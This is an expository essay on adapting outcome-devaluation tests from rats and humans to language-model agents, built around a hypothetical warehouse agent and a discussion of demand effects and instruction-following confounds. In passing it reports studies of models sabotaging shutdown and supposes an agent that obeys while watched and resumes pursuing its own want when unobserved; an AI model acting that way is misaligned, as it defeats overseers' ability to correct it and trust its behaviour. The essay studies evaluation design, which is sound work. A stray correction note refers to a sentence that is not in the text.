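# Instruction-following and demand effects in devaluation tests of language models

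## What a devaluation test measures, and what changes when the subject reads the announcement

Outcome devaluation is an experimental method from the psychology of learning. A researcher trains an animal to work for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and checks whether the animal keeps working for it. If the animal works less, it was probably working because it wanted the reward. Psychologists developed the test with rats around 1980 and later adapted it to people. Some researchers now want to run it on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. The easy way to devalue a reward for a language model is to tell it in writing that the reward is now worthless, but the model can react to that sentence in ways unrelated to the reward's value.

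### Training, devaluation, test

The pattern comes from two experiments that Adams and Dickinson reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind free, whatever they did. The experimenters then devalued one of the foods by letting each rat eat it and making the rat ill with an injection of lithium chloride, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005). One group acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group acquired an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two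 aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of having been ill cannot explain the difference.

Experimenters can devalue a food without using poison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, they fed mice for 45 minutes before the test, one day with the flavour the mice had been earning and another day with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning than after filling up on the other one.

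The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it did, a rat could press, taste the pellet, dislike it and press less, and the drop would show only that the rat had learned something in the last few minutes. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tested the same rats with and without pellets. Without pellets, rats with an aversion to sucrose pressed as much as rats without one. When pressing earned pellets again, the averse rats pressed less. A researcher who ran only the rewarded test would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the unrewarded test about why the rats had been pressing.

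Psychologists read a fall in unrewarded pressing as a sign of goal-directed action, which an animal takes because of the outcome it expects. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a change in the food's value can directly alter pressing only if the rat knows that pressing brings this food, and can also judge the food by its present needs and use that judgement in deciding whether to press. The lever itself has not changed, so the rat has to combine what it learned about pressing with what it learned separately about the food. If the rat keeps pressing at the old rate, psychologists call the pressing a habit, an action that a cue triggers because reward followed it in the past, whatever the outcome is worth now. Rats typically press less after devaluation if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was extensive.

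Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that deals with learning from reward, has a precise counterpart to this distinction, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) set out in *Predictive representations*. Reduced to a single step, an agent that plans computes the value Q of pressing at the moment of choice:

Q(press) = P(pellet | press) × R(pellet)

where P is the probability that a press brings a pellet and R is what a pellet is worth. Set R to zero and Q drops to zero at once, with no further pressing. Another kind of agent keeps Q(press) in memory as a single number and corrects it only after acting, by the rule Q ← Q + η(r − Q), where r is the reward just received and η sets the speed of learning. Illness in the home cage never touches that number. During a test without food r is zero for every animal, so the stored number sinks at the same rate in both groups, and that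 is another reason why the comparison with a control group carries the result.

### Means and ends in AI agents

Devaluation tests of AI agents are usually meant to show whether an agent has come to pursue for its own sake something it first pursued as a means. Training alone rarely reveals this, because an agent that has changed in this way and one that hasn't will behave alike as long as the means still leads to the original goal.

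Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a maze game that rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test mazes there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys could open nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two candidate goals, reward for chests alone and reward for both chests and keys. These goals call for nearly the same behaviour in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, but different behaviour in most mazes with ten keys and three chests.

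A language model can show something similar. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, walk across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Some of those moves would go that way by chance. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, so the agent may have moved towards the key as much because of the word "key" as because of any value it places on keys.

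*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm this confusion can do, using a toy problem with three states. A waiting state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the goal beyond it gives a large reward M, after which the agent faces a long wait before it can try again. Suppose the designer mistakenly assigns the stepping stone a reward of M/20. An agent that maximises this faulty reward stays on the stepping stone forever, because it collects M/20 at every step and could collect M only rarely. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means into ends has this result once M is large enough and the wait long enough. Their theorem concerns the reward that designers supply, whereas a devaluation test checks for the same confusion in the behaviour of a trained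 agent.

The interpretation used in rat experiments only partly applies here, though. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for poisoned food is working for something it no longer wants. An agent that has come to want the means for its own sake also persists when the means stops being useful, but its behavior is still goal-directed because the experimenter removed only one of its two reasons for valuing the means. Persistence alone therefore cannot distinguish a habit from a new goal. Distinguishing them requires a further test, such as offering a new job that also yields the means. An agent that wants the means should take the job, while a habit tied to the old job's cues gives it no reason to.

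### Blue vouchers

A language model produces text one piece at a time in response to the preceding text, called its context. The context usually begins with a system message, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the system, followed by messages from users. The model's output depends on the context, on its weights (the numbers set by training), and on a random draw among the options these leave open. After initial training on a large amount of text, developers train the model further to follow instructions, which in practice includes acting on what people evidently mean as well as what they literally write. To make an agent, a programmer runs the model in a loop where the model writes an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes the next action. Because the model's output is partly random, experimenters run an agent many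 times and count how often it persists.

Suppose such an agent runs a simulated warehouse, where its task is to ship orders. It needs boxes, which a supply shop sells for blue vouchers, and it earns the vouchers by sorting returned parcels. Over many rounds the agent has learned this, and it sorts parcels whenever boxes run low. Then it receives the user message "Blue vouchers are now worthless." From that point the software stops reporting vouchers earned and boxes bought, so the agent can't learn anything more from the results of its actions.

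This is announced devaluation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sketches a machine version of the test in which the experimenter can either announce the change or silently set the reward to zero in a separate phase. The silent change is closer to what happens to the rat, but the announcement is much easier to carry out.

Say the agent stops sorting parcels. On the intended explanation, it has done what the planning equation describes: sorting brings vouchers, vouchers now buy nothing, so sorting is pointless. At least three other explanations fit the same behaviour. (They use words like "guess" and "believe", which here describe how a model's behaviour depends on its context and imply nothing about experience.)

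On the stop-instruction reading, the agent stops because it took the announcement as an order. In most offices, a manager who mentions to a clerk that the vouchers are worthless is telling the clerk to quit collecting them, and training rewards a model for catching that sort of hint. An obedient agent would then stop even if it valued vouchers for their own sake. Its stopping might still be goal-directed, with the user's approval as the goal, but it would not show how the agent valued the vouchers. The announcement conflates whether the work is useful with whether it is welcome. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) separates these questions in a benchmark of office-style computer tasks. Two of its conditions permit the agent to take a shortcut, but the shortcut helps in only one of them, so a prohibition cannot explain a difference between those conditions.

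Responding to a lexical cue would take even less reasoning. In training text, "worthless", "cancelled" and "no longer" often come shortly before somebody gives something up. Such words may make the model more likely to stop by association, without working out which thing is worthless or what the job was for. An agent influenced this way might slow down after reading that red vouchers are worthless, even though it has never used them.

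The subject may also show a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by its guess about what the experimenter expects. The psychologist Martin Orne described this effect in humans, and Schulz and Scheuber include it among the things that can go wrong in machine experiments. A toy warehouse with coloured vouchers and an abrupt announcement looks a lot like an experiment. Worse, the published literature describes how goal-directed and habitual subjects behave after devaluation, and a model may have learned from those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber therefore warn that other models may predict the habit pattern from text alone, in which case an experimenter learns little from finding it.

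It can also be hard to tell whose wishes a model is acting on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a study of whether models aim at whatever scores their output, gives a programming example. A model learns that its grader rewards a certain style of code and starts writing in that style. It may be aiming for the grade, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. Similarly, in the warehouse, a guess about the experimenter and a wish to serve the user both leave the sorting table idle.

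### When the agent carries on

An agent that keeps sorting is no easier to interpret, because it may doubt the message. Developers train agents to distrust instructions that strangers plant in web pages and files, and an unexplained remark about vouchers could look like one. The agent may also treat the message as part of a puzzle and keep sorting to find out what the vouchers are still good for. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which chatbots placed bets on a losing slot machine. Half of the prompt versions mentioned possible hidden patterns, and a chatbot that keeps betting because of that hint may have nothing in common with a compulsive gambler.

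Or the agent may believe that the user still wants the parcels sorted. This seems to me the most likely of the three explanations, because a warehouse needs its returns sorted regardless of what the vouchers can buy, and nobody has cancelled the job.

[Correction: the sentence above that begins "This strikes" is garbled. It should read: "This is probably the likeliest of the three, since warehouses need their returns sorted whatever the vouchers buy, and nobody has withdrawn the job."]

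Something similar has already happened in research on whether models resist being shut down. Early studies reported high rates of sabotage in a simple maths task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that follow-up analysis traced much of this sabotage to ambiguous instructions and prompt wording.

An agent may continue working even after it accepts that the work is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports on agents that search for information with a tool that keeps failing. Without outside help, the agents rarely stopped searching and gave an answer, even after judging the results useless five times, so their persistence is poor evidence that they valued the results.

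Mistaking persistence for habit is an old problem. Turner and Balleine warn that a rat that ignores devaluation may be confused or have impaired goal-directed control. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found in *The evaluation of devaluation* that apparent habits were more common among human participants who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions.

Sometimes an animal does not learn that a food has been devalued until it tastes the food again. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which a single pairing of sucrose with illness left rats' lever pressing unchanged until they had tasted the sucrose again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla found that responding fell without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues then trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose. The action closest to the food declined immediately, while the earlier one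 declined only after the rats had tasted the sucrose again, which suggests a way to reconcile the findings.

A rat can fail to discover that its food has gone bad, but it has no sentence to interpret. People can mistake an announcement for an order or wonder what the experimenter hopes to see, and the way they learn something affects how they respond. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face was plainly visible, all three groups showed the same fear response, measured on the skin. When it flashed by too quickly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told showed no response.

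## What each explanation predicts, and the designs that separate them

The user in the warehouse made a statement about vouchers, without mentioning sorting or telling the agent to stop. But people often give orders by making statements like this, and philosophers and linguists have worked out in some detail how listeners recognise them. Their account explains how an agent could stop sorting parcels without caring what the vouchers buy, and it suggests tests that would identify such an agent.

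### How a remark becomes a request

A speaker can mean what she says and also mean something more. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) explains that somebody who says "I want you to do it" is stating her wishes but mainly making a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a passenger who tells another that he is standing on her foot. He will normally take this as a demand that he move.

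Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains how listeners work out what a speaker has left unsaid. Conversation is normally cooperative, so a listener expects each remark to serve the purpose at hand, and one of Grice's maxims is "Be relevant". In his example, a man stands beside a car that has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be pointless if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that, as far as the passer-by knows, it may well be open and have petrol to sell. Grice calls such an unstated conclusion an implicature, which the listener infers from the words, the context, background knowledge and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Grice wrote his maxims for the exchange of information but thought they should extend to directing what other people do.

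An agent can treat "Blue vouchers are now worthless" in the same way. The message comes from the user, who assigns the work and is unlikely to mention vouchers unless they have some bearing on it. The agent only deals with blue vouchers by sorting parcels to earn them, and the user can expect the agent to notice this. The agent can therefore infer that the user probably wants the sorting to stop.

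Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, models a listener as estimating the probability that the speaker meant a request at all. To test this, he had a caller telephone local merchants. She asked 30 of them "Do you close before seven tonight?" A yes or no would have answered the question, but only 13% gave just that, while 84% told her the closing time. When she asked another 30 "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", 97% simply gave the time. The second wording is a more conventional way to ask and also names the act she wanted. This experiment could not separate those two influences, but Clark expected listeners to be surer of a request when the speaker names the act.

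By that standard the voucher message is a very obscure request, since it mentions neither the agent nor the sorting. A model might therefore take the hint in some runs and miss it in others. If the agent persists in 40% of runs, that rate may depend only on how often the model takes the hint, and not on the value of the vouchers.

Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bertolet's sceptical view that the speaker only gives evidence of a hope or desire, and that we gain nothing by supposing a second speech act. McGowan and colleagues have replied with conditions that they think are enough for a second speech act. An experimenter doesn't need to settle this, because an agent can stop just by detecting the user's wish.

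It matters whether the agent interpreted the user as telling it to stop. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, describe a program that played the clerk at a railway information booth. A traveller asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and the clerk replies "Yes, at 3:15." The clerk may have taken the question as a request for the time, or he may have taken it literally, worked out what the traveller needed and decided to help. The reply is the same either way. The two explanations differ when the clerk can't give the time, because he has to give the traveller a reason only if he took the question as a request. Similarly, an idle agent in the warehouse may be complying with what it interpreted as an order, or it may have inferred that the user no longer needs the sorting.

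### Why it is not enough to leave the action out

An experimenter might hope to avoid all this by naming only the outcome. By this reasoning, if the message mentions only vouchers and the agent stops sorting, it must have used what it learned earlier about sorting earning vouchers. That looks like the combination of knowledge and value that psychologists look for in rats.

But an agent that infers an order needs the same knowledge, because it can't tell which job to stop unless it knows which one earns blue vouchers. Allen and Perrault build this into their program as a general rule. A listener who believes that a speaker wants to do something may infer that the speaker wants its effects, so recovering the speaker's plan takes knowledge of which actions have which effects. Both agents start from "sorting earns vouchers". The agent that plans for itself adds "vouchers buy nothing" and concludes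 "sorting is pointless", while the obedient agent adds "the user has written off vouchers" and concludes "the user wants no more sorting". If the experimenter erased their knowledge of which job earns what, both would carry on sorting.

Leaving the action out of the message does help rule out a lexical cue, especially if the agent has a second job. Suppose the agent sorts for blue vouchers and also counts stock for red vouchers, which buy tape. If it stops sorting after the message about blue vouchers but keeps counting, the word "worthless" has not simply slowed all its work. The agent has connected the right voucher with the right job, though it may have done so in order to obey.

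Schulz and Scheuber state as a rule that a result cannot discriminate between rival accounts that predict it equally well. Their example is learned helplessness, the passivity of animals that have received shocks they could not control. According to one theory, the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. According to another, passivity is the default under prolonged shock, and animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories fitted every shock experiment for decades, until Amat and colleagues silenced a region at the front of the brain in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. The first theory predicted that these rats would not be passive later, because they had had control, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had any.

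### Tests on which the explanations disagree

The most direct test crosses the value of the vouchers with an explicit instruction. Grice points out that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, so the experimenter can write "Blue vouchers are now worthless, but carry on sorting." An agent that stopped only because it took the devaluation as an order to stop should now keep going. The reverse condition is "Blue vouchers are still good, but stop sorting." An agent that obeys will stop even though the vouchers have kept their value.

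Another test changes how the agent learns that blue vouchers are worthless. Only somebody in a position of authority can issue a command, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a delivery driver who mentions it can't be commanding the agent to stop. If the agent reads it in the supply shop's log file, nobody is hinting, unless the agent suspects that the user planted the line. An agent that stops because sorting has become pointless should stop whichever way it finds out, provided that it believes all of the sources. Because it may distrust the log, the experimenter can give fresh copies of the agent the same context, ask them what ten blue vouchers will buy, and compare only those sources that produce the same answer. The agent may still be acting on what it thinks the user wants, since it may conclude from the log that the user would want the sorting stopped if he knew.

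To test whether the agent is responding only to the word "worthless", the experimenter can apply it to something irrelevant, for instance by announcing that green vouchers, which the agent has never handled, are worthless. But under Grice's maxim, a cooperative listener will look for a reason why the user mentioned green vouchers, and may infer, perhaps, that the blue ones will soon be worthless too. It would be safer to put the sentence in a routine bulletin addressed to the whole warehouse.

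Paraphrase also helps identify the effects of lexical cues. Grice expects many implicatures to survive rewording, since they usually depend on what the speaker said rather than how she said it. "The shop has stopped taking blue vouchers" should therefore carry the same hint as "Blue vouchers are now worthless", but any effect of the word "worthless" itself should disappear. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports that trivial changes of format can reverse a model's answers, so it is sensible to use several wordings anyway. However, paraphrase can't distinguish an order from a loss of value, since both survive rewording.

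The last of these tests replaces the announcement with an indirect cue, a fact from which the agent has to infer the loss of value. Some tasks for human participants work this way. "The storeroom is full of boxes" contains no alarming word, and the agent has to work out that it needs no more boxes, so vouchers are no use to it for now and sorting will not help. If a manager makes this remark, however, the agent can still read it as a hint to stop, much like the remark from the passenger with the sore foot. The cue therefore works best in a stock log that the agent reads as part of its normal routine. An agent that keeps sorting may have failed to draw the inference, so the experimenter should again put a direct question to fresh copies.

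The table gives the predictions for agents of which only one explanation is true. A real agent could easily be a mixture.

| Test | Loss of value | Stop-instruction | Lexical cue | Demand effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: "Worthless, but carry on" | Sorting falls, unless the request itself gives the agent a reason to sort | No fall | Sorting falls | Depends on what the agent thinks the experimenter expects |
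| User: "Still good, but stop" | No fall, unless the agent also values the user's approval | Sorting falls | "Stop" may itself act as a cue | Probably falls |
| Log file: "Blue vouchers are worthless" | Sorting falls | Little or no fall | Sorting falls | Smaller fall if the scene resembles ordinary work |
| Bulletin: "Green vouchers are worthless" | No fall | No fall | Sorting falls | Probably no fall |
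| Same fact from the user in other words | Falls every time | Falls nearly every time | Depends on the wording | Falls if the purpose stays obvious |
| Stock log shows a full storeroom | Sorting falls | Little or no fall | No fall | Smaller fall |

The demand effect is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because its prediction depends on the model's guess about what the experimenter wants, which the experimenter can't observe. A model that recognises "worthless, but carry on" as part of an experiment might stop to look goal-directed or continue to look obedient. Making the scenario less like an experiment reduces the problem, and asking other models to forecast the result can show how predictable it was from the text alone.

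### The arithmetic of the crossed design

Write P(v, i) for the persistence rate when the vouchers have value v and the user has given instruction i. The raw devaluation effect uses only runs without an instruction:

raw effect = P(valuable, none) − P(worthless, none)

The effect with the instruction held fixed takes the same difference among runs with "carry on", takes it again among runs with "stop", and averages the two:

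fixed effect = ½ [P(valuable, carry on) − P(worthless, carry on)] + ½ [P(valuable, stop) − P(worthless, stop)]

Here are invented persistence rates for two imaginary agents, with 100 runs for each figure.

| Instruction | Agent A, valuable | Agent A, worthless | Agent B, valuable | Agent B, worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| "Carry on sorting" | 96% | 88% | 95% | 40% |
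| "Stop sorting" | 12% | 6% | 45% | 5% |

Both agents have a raw effect of 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points, so an experimenter who used only the announcement could not tell them apart. With the instruction held fixed, agent A's effect is 8 points under "carry on" and 6 under "stop", an average of 7. Agent B's is 55 and 40, an average of 47.5. Agent A therefore loses nine-tenths of its apparent sensitivity to value when the instruction states what the user wants, while agent B keeps about two-thirds. Lin describes the general mistake, in which a study shows convincingly that a manipulation caused a change, but the manipulation does not represent the variable the researcher had in mind. Here the announcement did cause agent A's 70-point drop, but most of that drop was not a response to the loss of value.

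Rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference, so it helps to compare odds as well. Without an instruction, devaluation cuts agent A's odds of persisting from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 4, a factor of 36. The factor is about 3.3 under "carry on" and about 2.1 under "stop", so devaluation still has a much larger effect without an instruction. With 100 runs in each cell, the 8-point difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Showing that an agent ignores value entirely would take many more runs.

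The raw effect can also be too small. Suppose agent C assumes the returns need sorting whatever the vouchers buy. It might persist in 90% of runs before the announcement and 84% after it (these figures and the ones below are also invented), a raw effect of 6 points. If the user adds, in both conditions, "Nobody needs the returns any more, so sort them or not as you like," agent C might persist in 80% of runs with good vouchers and 15% with worthless ones, an effect of 65 points. This kind of permission seems to me a better control than either command, because it neither forbids nor demands the work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues similarly permitted the shortcut in both of the conditions they compared.

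However, adding an instruction can introduce a new distortion. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products. Raising a product's price also changed what the model assumed about details the prompt left out. For example, it assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. The simulated demand curve rose and then fell, whereas the curve from about 1,000 human participants sloped downwards. Gui and Toubia then stated the competing price in the prompt to hold it fixed, but this distorted the results in a different way. In their Coca-Cola example, the simulated shoppers bought whenever the price was no higher than the competing price and otherwise refused.

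A voucher announcement probably has the same kind of side effect, since the agent may assume that the warehouse is closing or that the user is annoyed. "Carry on" settles one of those questions, but it also draws attention to the user's wishes, and the agent may then ignore everything else. Agent A's 8 points could therefore be an underestimate.

Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not solve the underlying problem. They call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. A model that gets one of them right must then get the other wrong. For example, "What do you do when vouchers lose their value?" and "What do you do when your manager hints that you should stop?" both become "Blue vouchers are now worthless." They propose describing the experiment in the prompt, which reduced errors in every model they tried, by between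 1% and more than 60%. This makes sense for predicting shoppers' behaviour but not for a devaluation test, because it would tell the agent exactly what the experimenter is looking for. Their version also asks the model to predict somebody else's behaviour, whereas a devaluation test measures what the agent itself does.

### Is obedience a confound?

So far this report has treated obedience as something to subtract from the results, because it can hide what an agent wants. An agent that wants vouchers for their own sake may stop collecting them when told to, then start again when it is unobserved. If the experimenter counts that obedience as sensitivity to the vouchers' value, the agent will pass a test designed to detect agents like it.

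On the other hand, one can argue that an assistant has no private use for boxes. It wants boxes because the user wants orders shipped, and it wants vouchers because they buy boxes. If it learns that the user no longer wants the sorting done, the sorting really has lost its value, and a goal-directed agent ought to stop. For Allen and Perrault, an essential part of helpfulness is adopting another agent's goal and then trying to achieve it. They mention a shop assistant who hears "Where are the steaks?" and answers "How many do you want?" He has adopted the customer's goal, and he would have no reason to keep fetching steak if the customer lost interest in it. Subtracting obedience from such an agent would also remove its reason for doing the work.

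A small addition to the planning equation shows how much there is to this. Let U stand for whatever it is worth to the agent that the user wants the sorting done:

Q(sort) = P(voucher | sort) × R(voucher) + U

Suppose the voucher term is worth 5 when vouchers are good and 0 when they are worthless, and doing nothing is worth 3. With no instruction, U is 0, so the agent sorts when vouchers are good and stops when they are worthless. "Carry on" sets U to 10, which makes sorting worth 15 with good vouchers and 10 with worthless ones, so the agent sorts in both cases. "Stop" sets U to −10, and the agent stops in both. This agent takes full account of the vouchers' value every time, yet its raw effect is 100 points and its fixed effect is zero, so it looks like a more extreme version of agent A. A small effect under "carry on" therefore does not prove that an agent is insensitive to value, because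 the request to carry on gives sorting a value of its own.

One design that can separate the explanations offers the agent a choice between two jobs that the user wants equally. The user says that sorting and stock-counting are both welcome and that the agent should divide its time as it sees fit. The agent then reads in the shop's log that blue vouchers no longer buy anything. U is the same for both jobs and cancels out of the comparison, so only the vouchers can favor one job over the other. An agent that takes account of what the vouchers buy should move to counting, whereas one that only follows instructions has been given none that would make it switch. Rat experiments that devalue one food and leave another alone use the same logic.

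Such a choice does not show whose goal the agent is pursuing, since it may prefer useful vouchers for the user's sake. Defenders of the obedience explanation can accept this, but they should be more reluctant to treat "what the user wants" as a single thing, because a user's latest hint can conflict with the user's actual aim. Suppose orders are waiting and the user says blue vouchers are worthless, but the shop's current price list shows that they still buy boxes. An agent that has adopted the aim of shipping orders has a reason to query the message before it stops, whereas an agent that follows hints does not. An agent that stops without querying the message may also have trusted the user over the price list, so the experimenter would need to check what it believed.

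How much this matters depends on the claim. The plain announcement is enough to test whether an agent will drop a project when its operator cancels it, because obedience is part of what is being tested. It can also test whether an agent knows which job earns which voucher, since the agent needs that knowledge to obey. A raw effect from a user's message is weak evidence that the agent will stop useless work overnight, when nobody is there to tell it the work is useless. The log-file test is much closer to that situation. The claim that an agent does not want vouchers for their own sake is the hardest to test, because obedience can completely hide such a want. In that test, the agent must be free to keep collecting vouchers and have good reason to think that the user does not mind either way.

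## Experiments with people: told devaluation and demand effects

Psychologists often devalue a reward by telling human participants that it has lost its value, which is quicker than making them ill or feeding them until they are full. Participants can misread the announcement in much the same ways as the agent in the warehouse. Some experimenters tell participants to stop working for the devalued reward, while others only state a fact about it, and the results help show how much the instruction matters.

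### Orders to hold back

The most common human test with an announced devaluation is the slips-of-action task. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, gave it to 28 healthy adults. Participants saw a closed box on a screen with an animal pictured on its front, and pressed one of two keys. The correct key revealed a different animal inside and points worth money, while the other revealed an empty box. Over 96 trials, participants learned the correct key for each of six boxes and which animal was inside.

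The experimenters then showed all six hidden animals for five seconds, with crosses over two of them. A cross meant opening a box with that animal inside would now lose points. The closed boxes then reappeared for one second each, and participants had to press the correct key if the animal inside was still valuable and hold back if it was not. They saw no results until the end, and the crosses changed from block to block. The score is the percentage of boxes with valuable animals for which a participant pressed the key, minus the same percentage for boxes with crossed-out animals, so it is 100 for somebody who makes no mistakes and 0 for somebody who ignores the crosses.

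A participant can score 100 without caring about the animals or the points, just by following the rule "don't press if there is a donkey inside". She must still remember which box holds the donkey, just as an obedient agent must know which job earns blue vouchers. A low score may mean that she has a strong habit, or that she forgot what was in the boxes or where the crosses were. Sjoerds and colleagues found that people with better visual short-term memory tended to score higher. Such abilities also seemed to explain at least part of the link between this score and a separate measure of planning.

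Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, used a control test for some of these demands. They put the crosses on the closed boxes instead of on what the boxes contained. Participants still had to remember two crosses and hold back within a second, but they no longer had to recall what was inside. The same 39 people took both tests:

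| What the experimenters crossed out | Presses on valuable trials | Presses on crossed-out trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents | 81.2% | 30.7% | 50.5 |
| The closed boxes | 86.8% | 18.2% | 68.6 |

Participants made about three-fifths as many slips when they did not need to think about the contents, so a large part of the raw slip rate probably has nothing to do with outcomes. The remaining 12.5 percentage points reflect the extra work of recalling what each box holds. However, both tests include an instruction to hold back, so subtracting one slip rate from the other cannot remove the effect of following instructions. The warehouse equivalent would be to compare "Stop sorting" with "Stop whichever job earns blue vouchers". An agent could obey both without valuing vouchers.

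It is also unclear how well the slips-of-action score predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Linnebank and colleagues had participants put differently coloured covers on their front-door key and a dummy key next to it, then swap the covers after three or six weeks. The scores did not predict how much the swap increased mistakes, effort or time at the door, only how much it increased the attention people paid to their keys.

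An instruction to withhold some responses can also suppress responses it was not meant to cover. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 29 people over six days to contact volunteer organisations on behalf of a character called Sam, who enjoyed either meeting people or being out in nature. They then told participants that Sam was bored with one of these, and that they must withhold responses to the organisations that led to it or lose points. Participants had 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare on each trial. Habits are supposed to be fast, so the researchers expected the most slips when preparation time was shortest.

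The raw number of slips rose slightly with more time. But when participants had less than half a second, they also failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials where Sam still wanted the outcome, and they did this less often as the time increased. When Rafei and colleagues compared responses for the devalued outcome with responses for the valued one, slips instead fell slightly with more time. Two of the 29 participants had done the opposite of what the instructions asked, and removing them eliminated much of the raw increase. Memory also mattered. Before the test, participants correctly answered only 79% of questions about which organisation led to which outcome, down from 93% in the first session. These results are another reason to give an agent a second job that the announcement doesn't affect, and to look at individual runs as well as the average.

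### Full containers and full warehouses

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, used information and a small cost to give participants a reason to stop working for a reward, but did not tell them to stop. In their first experiment, 90 people recruited online played two interleaved games, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. Players knew that coins of each colour went into their own container, which could fill up, and they had to answer seven questions about the rules correctly before they could start. After 200 trials the experimenters stopped showing the results of choices. Four trials later they showed players that one container was full, so further coins of that colour would add nothing to their pay.

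The test had ten trials in each game, and Gillan and colleagues scored each player by subtracting the number of responses for worthless coins from the number for valuable ones. The scores clustered at 10 and 0. Players who scored 10 always responded for the valuable coins and never for the worthless ones, while those who scored 0 responded equally often for both.

The players who scored 0 had probably not misunderstood the message. When Gillan and colleagues gave everyone four seconds to grab coins from a mixed display, players took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. Their selectivity in this test was not significantly related to their selectivity in the game. But responding on all ten worthless trials cost only ten cents, about a fifth of the average bonus, and some players may not have minded losing that much.

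How people had learned the game predicted how they responded to the full container. Each choice led to one picture 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, and each picture had its own chance of producing a coin. If a player wins a coin after landing on the less likely picture, a player who plans should switch to the other choice, which leads to that picture more often, while one who only repeats rewarded choices will stick with the same choice. Players who planned more were more sensitive to the full container, but the tendency to repeat rewarded choices had no detectable relation to that sensitivity. It is hard to see why willingness to obey would produce this pattern. General attentiveness might, although the number of attempts players needed on the comprehension questions did not explain it.

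The second experiment resembles the choice between sorting and stock-counting described earlier. On every trial, ninety-five people had to choose, at no cost, between an option that usually led to gold and one that usually led to silver. The experimenters first made one colour much more likely to pay out, until players were picking that option 72% of the time, and then announced that its container was full. Players could not take this as a hint to stop playing, because the game did not let them stop. Those who had planned more were again more sensitive to the change. However, sensitivity was now also related to performance on the comprehension questions, so confusion may explain some of the persistence.

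Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, controlled for the announcement itself. They used a free-operant task, in which the subject may respond at any time. For four or eleven days, 133 people played a game on their phones whenever they liked. Each visit cost one unit of gold and had a one-in-three chance of finding 15 units, which the experimenters later exchanged for money. On the third or tenth day, players learned on their fifth visit that the warehouse was full and could store no more gold until the next day. As a control, on the days before and after, they learned at the same point that it was half full, which didn't affect what they could earn. They had to type a random three-letter code to get past either message, and on all three days clouds hid what they found from the third visit onwards.

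The half-full days therefore included the interruption, the picture of the warehouse, the typing and the clouds. If players made fewer visits only on the full day, none of these can be the reason. An experimenter could test an agent the same way by comparing "The storeroom is full of boxes" with "The storeroom is half full of boxes", which differ by one word and would attract about the same amount of attention.

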